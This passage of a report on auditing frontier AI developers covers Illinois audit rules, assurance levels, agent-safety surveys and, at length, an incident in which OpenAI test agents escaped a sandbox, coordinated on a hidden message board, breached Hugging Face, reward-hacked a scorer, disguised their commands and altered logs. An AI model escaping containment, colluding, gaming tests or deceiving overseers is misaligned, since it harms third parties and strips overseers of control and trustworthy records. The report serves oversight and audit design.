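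The act covers catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. From 2028, each large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law could therefore apply to a containment failure inside a developer's own cluster even if the developer had never released the model.

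From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after reaching the threshold if that is later, a developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power.

The law firm Cooley (2026) rightly sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. But the developer writes the framework that the auditor judges it against. If the developer promises break-out tests before any internal use, the auditor can check for them and report if they are missing. If it promises only to "assess containment", twenty weak tests might be enough. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices,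 but doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark.

The access rules are stronger. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict notes and copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe the nature of its redactions and the reasons for them as far as secrecy allows. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted version, although another clause allows for the possibility that they will hold an unredacted one.

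Only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to WSGR Data Advisor. A fact sheet by the technology supplier Carahsoft lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

California's binding frontier law, SB 53, was a model for Illinois's law but contains no comparable audit duty. The two California bills in the table addressed who should do the checking. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. DLA Piper (2026) found in July that Illinois had the only AI law in the United States requiring third-party audits.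 A draft federal bill would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme.

The EU code of practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing whether they manage severe risks adequately, and the results go to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can give this work to an internal department or an outside firm. Separately, the code calls for independent outsiders to evaluate some models, with exceptions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the code and California's law. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might circumvent oversight. Someone relying on the framework for assurance about an internal coding agent would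 need to check whether it covers that agent.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary, and *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its clauses. Each company commits to internal controls during training and deployment, including controls to keep its models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work and that any problems are fixed, an outside "auditor or evaluator" independently assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

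The outside evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Accountants call this operating effectiveness, and it doesn't cover whether the controls are well designed. If the monitor in the containment example watches only for attempts to reach the internet, it can work perfectly for a year while an agent breaks into the company's payroll system. An evaluator who kept to the wording could still report that the monitor operated as intended, so the board committee should also ask for an opinion on what the monitor was intended to do.

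Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the firms being audited will set the criteria. Desai (2026), in the Fortune opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also does not settle who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. For example, one evaluator might have helped to design the controls, or agreed to a scope that left out the major risks.

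Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. The rules she wants, such as minimum qualifications, conflict-of-interest disclosures and independent quality reviews, would favour firms like hers. She also praises the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC without mentioning that Schellman audits against AIUC-1. Her point about the wording of the accord is still correct, and she concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. For example, an accountant may not know how to provoke an agent into escaping, and a technical evaluator may never have tested whether a company follows its own release procedure.

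The Illinois act addresses part of the objection. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the act does not require auditors to be accredited, and a developer can replace an auditor whose report it disliked the next year.

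ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, would start with government examiners and bring in accredited private verifiers only once the market for them is robust enough to resist capture by the developers. Even then, the government would decide whether a developer had met its obligations. This would stop companies from choosing their own examiners, but the government would have to compete with developers to recruit people who can test frontier models.

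### What different levels of access can reveal

An auditor's qualifications are of limited use if she can see only what the company chooses to show her. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much an audit could have found. The proposed audits cover the whole company, because a risk can arise from its computers or its decisions as easily as from a model.

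| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, safety cases and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
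| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

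An AAL-1 auditor would learn little about the coding agent's containment. She could ask the model to write attack code and read the company's description of its cluster, but would largely have to trust that description. At AAL-2 she could repeat a sample of the 300 break-out attempts, look at logs, and ask engineers whether anyone had recently connected a new service. She would still have to assume that the clusters she sampled resemble the rest. At AAL-3 she could enter any cluster and would hear about changes soon after they happened.

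The wording of a conclusion should also differ by assurance level. For AAL-1, Brundage and colleagues give the example of auditors who, over three weeks, "found no evidence" that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Accountants use the same negative form for limited assurance. In the AAL-2 example, the auditors state positively that they reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it had followed its model release procedure.

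In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues regarded AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon and expected it to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. The group includes staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models, and of AIUC, so some of its members work for organisations that could gain from more auditing. The levels draw on precedents from other industries. The entries in the table are expectations about what auditors would find, not measured detection rates.

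The cost estimates are very uncertain. They are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford AAL-2, but the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is about the same as the price of an AAL-2 audit, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to buy one. The Illinois act's access clause is broad enough for AAL-2 work, but the act does not say how long an audit must last, so a developer might try to satisfy it with a few weeks of reading and interviews.

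### Evaluators who stay

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic unilaterally committed to this. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

An evaluator embedded at the company could help with evidence that an annual audit handles badly. If engineers connect a web cache to the research cluster in March, she can ask that week whether anyone has tested it. An auditor who arrives in December has to find the change in a record, if one exists. But an evaluator who spends years in the same office may become reluctant to embarrass her colleagues, and she depends on the company for access. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles, and at AAL-3 they would have someone other than the audited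 company pay for the audit.

Neither pledge is evidence about a control. To judge the access a pledge leads to, an outsider needs to know who the evaluators are, which systems they can enter, whether they can publish criticism without permission, and what happens when they object to a training run. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach came out before the pledges, so it can't count as a result of them. In November, OpenAI named its advisory group and the board committee as reviewers. Both belong to the organisation and would not meet ISO/IEC's definition of a third party.

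### Auditors on the inside

The argument for internal audit is that employees can usually see more than outside investigators. An internal audit department assesses a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board, so the managers it examines can't easily suppress its findings. Listed companies and banks have had such departments for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of assurance this extensive at frontier developers. The developers commissioned outside tests of particular models and obtained security certificates, but their internal use of models before release remained largely unexamined.

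The first design choice is what to audit. For the coding agent, an audit of the model would test whether it tries to escape. An audit of the system would test whether the network settings, logs and monitor contain it, and an audit of governance would examine who can stop a run and whether they have ever done so. Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but also as the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date. System audits stay current longer and can draw on ordinary security expertise. Governance audits stay current longest and cost least.

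A developer with a limited budget might reasonably start by testing the system. If the sandbox holds against a very capable attacker, the developer depends less on knowing the agent's intentions. The developer would still need to audit the model, because the next agent may be better at attacking sandboxes than the one used in the test.

The company must also decide whom to employ. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company but may struggle to criticise a founder. An outside firm looks more independent but needs access to sensitive systems. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, where an internal chief audit executive brings in specialists and gives each only the access the job requires. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, this arrangement is still first-party work, so its reports can inform the board but shouldn't replace an outside audit.

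Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models appeared roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would skip about two out of three releases. They suggest that a developer could audit its governance once a year, its containment every quarter, and a model whenever it gains important new abilities.

The last choice is what information the auditor can see. Sharing policies and organisation charts carries little security risk, but they don't show whether staff follow the policies. Interviews and incident records reveal more. Code, logs and model internals provide the best evidence but would do the most damage if they leaked. One option is to let the auditor examine such material in a clean room but not take it away.

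The White House Accord gives its internal team the job of ensuring both that the controls operate and that the company fixes any problems, so the team is not necessarily an audit department of this kind. If the same engineers run the monitor, repair it and report that it works, they are reviewing their own work. The board committee can reduce this risk by hearing from auditors who have no part in running the controls.

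### The developers' case for confidentiality and speed

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. A full description of a sandbox would help anyone trying to break into it, and each person given access to a model's internals is another person a spy could steal them from. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential. They want auditors because publishing everything would be dangerous, but the public would otherwise have to rely on the company's word.

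The argument is a better reason to restrict how auditors work than to keep them out. An auditor can read the break-out tests on the company's premises and publish a conclusion without describing the route a tester nearly found. Redactions can hide embarrassing findings as well as secrets, but a second auditor with access to the unredacted report could check whether the first had allowed too many.

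The harder objection is that audits would delay releases. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and a developer that had to finish one before every release might hold back a useful model while its competitors released theirs, or delay replacing a worse model with a safer one. OpenAI acknowledges that its own new requirements slow its releases and says it accepts this to gain greater confidence.

Much of the delay comes from auditing every new model from scratch. A company's rules for stopping a run may stay the same for a year, and its sandbox for several months, so an auditor can examine both before the next model exists. Once it does, the auditor only needs to check what has changed and test whether the new agent can defeat the old safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division between periodic deep assessments, reviews triggered by major changes, and automatic monitoring. Under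 their proposal, findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

This saves time only if the developer does not treat the earlier findings as approval of the new model. Break-out tests with the new agent might take only a few days, but the developer has to run them before giving the agent a month of work inside the company.

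## What disclosures, surveys and incidents show about stated controls

Break-out tests help an outsider only if the developer runs them and shares the results. Public results from any kind of safety test are rare for agents already on sale. Public documents can't show what companies do in private, so the remaining evidence comes from surveys, in which companies describe their own controls, and from incidents in which a control failed.

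### What developers publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest count, covering 30 systems chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, a system had to work largely unsupervised, plan towards a broad goal, change things in the outside world through tools, and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be important by at least one measure, such as having a developer worth $1 billion or more, and be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming. This last condition excludes a specialised refund agent but includes platforms on which a retailer might build one, such as those of Salesforce and Zapier.

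Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers did not test the agents. Eight of the fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%).

| What the Index found at the end of 2025 | Agents out of 30 |
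|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard documented, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 | 25 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent documented | 20 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation documented | 9 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| No internal safety results published | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Third-party testing documented | 3 |

The first and fifth rows together imply that at least 20 agents came with a compliance standard but no published safety results. A buyer of one of these could read about an audit of the company but not a test of the agent. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) for the agent itself instead of the underlying model, though one of the paper's case studies gives the number as two.

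The three agents with documented outside tests were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four others fall into neither of the last two rows. Some disclosures are hard to classify. HubSpot, for example, names the firm that penetration-tested its Breeze agents but doesn't give the method or results.

Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent. The difference matters for the 25 agents without published results, because a vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly and show the report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, but a vendor whose results are private had no public evidence to cite. The count therefore reflects only public information, so 25 is an upper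 limit on how many of these agents went untested, and the true number could be much lower.

A documented stop button is also only a claimed control, because the researchers did not test any of them. Four autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A retailer using such a platform might hesitate to stop one misbehaving refund agent if doing so also shut down the agents that answer customers' questions.

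### Surveys on stopping an agent

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked 681 European respondents how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident. Of these, 59% did not know, and 21% said within half an hour. Only 42% were confident that they could investigate a serious AI failure and explain it to their leadership or to a regulator. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* released the results early, and the figures here come from Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down*.

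People who don't know how fast their organisation could stop an AI system may work for one that could do it in a minute. An auditor at a large bank, for example, may never have asked the engineers on duty. The question also covered AI systems in general, so the answers are only weak evidence about agents. Still, a board would ask these people, and most of them didn't know.

Most surveys with questions specifically about agents come from companies that sell related products. Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries. The Nexus Guard's *63% of Organizations Cannot Stop Their Own AI Agents* reports that 63% of respondents could not restrict an agent to its authorised purpose and 60% could not terminate a misbehaving one. The title therefore uses the figure for restricting agents to describe stopping them. TechInformed reports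 that 55% could not isolate an AI system from the wider network.

TechInformed also puts adoption of monitoring and human oversight at 56% to 59%, and of containment measures, including network isolation, at 37% to 40%. The containment figures don't quite match the earlier finding that 55% cannot isolate a system, since the other 45% presumably can. Even a random sample of 225 would have a sampling error of about six percentage points in either direction. The comparison between monitoring and containment is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same people answered both sets of questions. It suggests that many companies could detect an agent misbehaving but do little about it.

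A survey by Writer, whose agent platform is in the Index, found that 35% of organisations could not shut down a rogue agent. Wondrasek (2026), in *The 35% Problem*, acknowledges that the method is unverified but considers the finding corroborated by Kiteworks' 60%. This corroboration is weak because the estimates are 25 points apart, though part of the gap may come from the wording, since stopping an agent "rapidly" is a stricter test than stopping it at all.

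Headlines can change a survey's meaning further. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a survey of 230 American banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks. The survey asked in which area of AI risk their bank was *least prepared*. Kill switches received 34% of the answers and reporting AI failures to regulators 38%, for a total of 72%. Even a bank well prepared in every area would have a weakest one, so the survey doesn't measure how many banks lack a kill switch.

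Companies also report many incidents. The security company Token Security commissioned a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026. The Paypers reports that most of their organisations had found previously unknown agents, and that nearly two-thirds had had an incident involving agents in the past year. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* cites a higher figure from a survey of 919 executives and practitioners by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. In that survey, 88% reported security incidents involving agents, while 82% of the executives said that their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions.

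The two percentages may describe different groups of respondents, and an incident can be anything from a blocked request to a stolen database. If an agent tried something forbidden and the policy stopped it, both answers could be correct. The percentages therefore don't show that most of these executives are wrong.

All of these surveys ask people what they think of a control. A more useful survey would ask when, if ever, the organisation last stopped an agent in a drill, how long that took, and which of the agent's tasks were still running afterwards.

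### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into vulnerable programs, so OpenAI ran the agents without the filters that stop customers from using its models for such attacks, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests run in a "highly isolated environment", where agents could reach only an internal service for installing software packages. By then, agents had used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

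OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand, but does not describe the tests. OpenAI also had evidence that the isolation was failing. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving messages for one another in the package service. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
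|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and another alert led responders to signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
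| 8–13 July | OpenAI did not notice that agents were online again | The tests continued |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and on 20 July found the link to Hugging Face |

Under Zhao's rule for auditable claims, a single recorded case of forbidden internet access contradicts the claim that agents cannot reach the internet. Someone at OpenAI had seen such cases about six weeks before the break-in. The responders in June identified the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later did not know it existed. Rather than more logging, OpenAI needed someone with the responsibility to compare the alerts with the claim that the sandbox was secure, and the authority to stop the tests if the alerts contradicted it.

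OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning. It covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. The statement "OpenAI monitors its agents' reasoning" would have been broadly accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed that it covered the most dangerous experiments.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the system would handle the next incident, because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one.

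The agents' conduct also depended heavily on the tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents most involved also had unusually large reasoning budgets. A tester who gave agents short, solvable tasks might therefore have concluded that the sandbox was secure without seeing the conditions under which it failed.

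OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders should pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule's value depends on which alerts get that rating. The alert of 27 June concerned real activity, but even under this rule the run would have continued if staff had rated the alert lower. As with the companies in ISACA's poll, drills would show whether OpenAI's staff can meet the deadline.

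### The records that revealed it

Hugging Face's own security team detected the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents were responsible.

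The two investigations were linked by matching OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own incident, and its investigators had also come across OpenAI's package service and the same outside account. Neither company had written the other's records, so the match was strong evidence that both were investigating the same event.

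Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own logs and from logs the agents had left on an outside system, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The security company behind that article had independently recovered 510 files from two public repositories that the agents used for storage. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had supplied those files, which cover less than nine of the operation's roughly 108 hours.

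OpenAI also invited in two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at its offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

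The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July explanation of the attack, which was that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce every answer. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI's version did not check for this. Guarding the solutions more closely would therefore have done little to prevent the attack. METR based this account partly on the agents' written reasoning, which can be unreliable, but the messages also show agents sharing and confirming the method for producing answers days before the break-in.

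The investigators' access determined much of what they found. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then traced 100 random messages to their senders and estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. They revised their report significantly during the investigation, so stopping after two days would have produced a less accurate account.

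In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out more successful tampering. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, adds that agents altered some activity logs they could reach, but that these were not the source of the transcripts. Investigators could rely on the transcripts largely because, by luck, the agents had not managed to edit the originals.

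The volume of material created a further problem of independence. The three investigators did not have time to read the transcripts themselves, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. METR caught several errors, including an overly charitable summary of a deceptive act, and says it may not have noticed if the model had lied.

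METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation. Readers can rely on METR for how the agents behaved, but they depend on OpenAI and advisers it engaged, such as the security firm CrowdStrike, for why the sandbox and the monitoring failed. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes, but acknowledges that some of METR's own editorial decisions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. One reader on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

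METR wants investigations of serious incidents to go further, with outside experts able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In this case, the investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had locked it away. An embedded evaluator, of the kind OpenAI has since promised, might have heard about the June alert while there was still time to act on it.

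### Incidents without a denominator

The breach was not an isolated case. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes, faked results and attempts to hide what the agent had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. Readers cannot turn 44 incidents into a failure rate without knowing how many times the agents ran and how thoroughly each company looked, because a company that searched its logs more carefully could easily appear worse.

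The Index has the same difficulty. It lists eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. One is Claude Code, the only agent for which the Index found information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI's agent, which had information in only one field, is not on the list. Security researchers probably spend more time on popular products, and companies that publish more give outsiders more to find, so this pattern doesn't suggest that disclosure causes incidents.

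OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which gives a rough denominator for the Hugging Face breach. If there were at least 20,000, the 700 that joined the attack were at most 3.5% of the total. The agents shared their discoveries and gave each other tasks, so this percentage is not the chance that any one agent would attack a company. Far fewer might have joined without the message board, and thousands might have joined if they had had more time or made another discovery.

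Successful controls are even harder to count. OpenAI noted in its technical report that the agents also made various attempts that failed. The public knows about these only because other attempts succeeded and led to an investigation. If the sandbox had stopped every attempt, OpenAI would have had little reason to publish anything, and readers would have had no evidence that the control worked when agents tried to get past it.

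An incident can still show *how* a control failed. OODA Loop reports that in March an agent at Meta passed every identity check but exposed sensitive data to employees not authorised to see it. The checks seem to have worked as intended, so the weakness was probably in their design.

### Incidents at companies with certificates

Twenty-five of the 30 agents in the Index had a documented compliance standard and eight had known incidents or concerns, so at least three had both. Most of these standards do not require a test of the agent, so this overlap does not mean that an auditor made a mistake. The published findings do not show whether any of these companies later had a certificate suspended or withdrawn. A certificate for ChatGPT as customers use it might not have covered the research systems from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

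AIUC-1 certificates would provide a better test, because each covers named agents. For example, UiPath, a business-automation company, obtained a certificate in March 2026 that covers its document-extraction agents and two other products. TechIntelPro's *UiPath Achieves First AIUC-1 Certification for AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that these products went through more than 2,000 technical evaluations. So far, there seem to be no public reports of an incident involving an AIUC-1-certified agent or of a suspended certificate.

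This is weak evidence of how well the scheme works. Suppose 20 agents had held certificates for a year, each with a 2% chance of a serious public incident. The chance of seeing none would be about 67% (0.98 to the power of 20), even if certification made no difference. Smaller incidents might also be known only to the vendor, its customers and its insurer.

A buyer can look up a vendor's certificate in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry, but a list of current holders would not show which vendors had lost their certificates after an incident. To show this, the registry would have to keep listing suspended and withdrawn certificates, with the date, the reason, and the version of the agent involved.

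## One control followed through every framework

Public incidents are still too few to rank the frameworks by results, but it is possible to work out what each would ask about the same agent. The retailer's refund agent may pay up to $200 on its own, and a manager must approve anything above that. AIUC used a similar case in its response to the Financial Stability Board, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. It matched that risk with five kinds of evidence, numbered as in AIUC-1:

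- D003.1: the configuration that decides which tools the agent may call and checks each call;
- D003.2: a limit on the rate or size of transactions;
- D003.3: records of the tool calls;
- D003.4: human approval of sensitive actions, where the company has selected that option;
- D004.1: an outside test in which someone tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions beyond its scope.

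The bank's question about the manager concerns D003.4, the only optional item of the five. AIUC also wants the final report to record the pass mark, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the risk that remains. The institution using the agent then decides whether it can accept that risk.

### What would satisfy each assessor

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would accept the retailer's own risk assessment, test record and change approvals. She visits every year but may not check this agent, so the evidence about its limit could date from the launch.

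In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, the software vendor that hosts the agent would have to list refund approval among its controls. The auditor would then pick large refunds from the vendor's records and check that each had an approval dated before the payment. If the report covers January to December and the bank reads it the following October, the evidence is between 9 and 21 months old.

Under STAR for AI, a Level 1 entry needs only the company's own answers. At Level 2, the auditor would want an approved list of the agent's actions and interfaces, and reports from specialists who had tried to make the agent overpay. The company and its testers supply both. The auditor may use existing reports, so some of her evidence may be as old as those reports.

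AIUC-1 requires more recent evidence about the agent itself. The vendor supplies the configuration and logs, which the audit firm reviews once a year. AIUC produces the test results, which should never be more than about three months old.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act probably does not apply to a refund agent. If it did, the retailer would only have to show that the system automatically logs events as it runs, even if those logs could not prove that a manager approved a payment.

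Under Zhao's auditable-claim method, the retailer would first have to write a more exact claim. The claim might be that every payment over $200 that the agent made to a customer from January to June had a manager's approval for that customer and amount, logged before the payment, under version 2 of the refund policy. The payment processor would supply records of the payments and the authorisation server would supply records of the approvals, and both must cover those six months. The verdict remains valid after June because the claim covers only that period.

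| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type 2 | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 | AI Act, Article 12 | Auditable claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | The company's management of AI | A service company's controls | A company's AI controls | A named agent | A high-risk AI system | One statement about an agent's actions |
| Author of the criteria | Two international standards bodies | American accountants' body; the company chooses its controls | An industry body | The company that issues the certificate | EU legislators | The operator, preferably in agreement with the auditor |
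| Highest rung of evidence required | Operating records, mostly of staff procedures | Operating records of the listed controls | Level 1: statement. Level 2: configuration and test reports | Outside test results, with operating records | Operating records | A record outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it |
| Who tests the agent | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | Specialists engaged by the company | The certificate's issuer | Nobody, under this article | Nobody; the auditor compares records |
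| Frequency | Yearly visits; new certificate every three years | Usually yearly | Depends on the level and the audit | Tests quarterly, controls yearly | Continuous recording | Once for each period claimed |
| Trigger for reassessment | Significant changes, which the company assesses itself | The next audit period | Significant changes | The next quarter; the vendor tests listed changes itself | None in this article | A new period or policy version |
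| What the public sees | The certificate | Usually nothing; customers may get the report | A registry entry | The certificate and a registry entry | Nothing | Whatever the operator publishes |
| Consequence of failure | Correction, or suspension of the certificate | A reported exception or a qualified opinion | Level 1: none from an assessor. Level 2: adverse findings | Repair and retest, or no certificate | Action by a regulator | A verdict of "contradicted"; any penalty depends on a contract |

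### A second payment tool

Suppose an engineer connects a goodwill tool in April so the agent can compensate customers for late deliveries. The tool pays through the same processor but sends nothing to the approval queue. The manager's screen keeps working normally. By the end of June, the agent has made 1,000 refunds above $200 through the refund tool, all approved, and 60 goodwill payments above $200 without approval.

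None of the six texts discusses this fault, and no record exists of assessors facing this case. The predictions below are inferences from each text's instructions to assessors, and any of them could be wrong if an assessor is unusually curious or careless.

The auditable-claim method would be the most reliable at finding the missing approvals. The auditor starts from the processor's list, looks for an approval for each payment over $200, and finds 60 payments without one. If the approval log is complete, a single missing approval contradicts the claim. Zhao takes this method from financial auditing, which checks separately whether the recorded events happened (occurrence) and whether every event was recorded (completeness). The manager's approval log passes the occurrence check, since all 1,000 approved refunds are real, but checking completeness requires a source outside that log.

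The retailer could still defeat the method by wording its claim narrowly. The auditor would find the claim that "every refund had an approval" supported, but it leaves out goodwill payments. The method could also be inconclusive. If the goodwill tool issued gift cards, they would not be on the processor's list, and the auditor would need evidence that the agent had no other way to give away money. Without that evidence, she should report the claim as undecidable.

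The SOC 2 auditor's result depends on where she draws her sample. The approval queue is the natural place to test an approval control, but every refund she samples there will have an approval, whether she takes 25 or 250. If she instead takes 25 at random from the processor's list of payments over $200, she has about a 77% chance of picking at least one of the 60 that had no approval. If she searches the whole list for payments without an approval, she finds all 60. An auditor who samples only from the queue has done nothing improper, because she has tested the control the vendor described, and the vendor did not mention the goodwill tool.

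An AIUC-1 tester has a good chance of finding the tool by using it. When the agent refuses a $500 refund, the tester can complain about a late delivery instead and see whether the money arrives. But if the last tests were in March, the next may not come until June, after most of the 60 payments have gone out.

The vendor's own procedures could miss the change in the meantime. AIUC-1's list of changes that need approval and internal testing does not name new tools, although AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board does. A vendor could still count new tools among the "other changes" that have a material effect. AIUC-1 also expects companies to restrict an agent to approved services and to raise an alert when it tries to reach others, but neither measure helps if the engineer adds the goodwill tool to the approved list.

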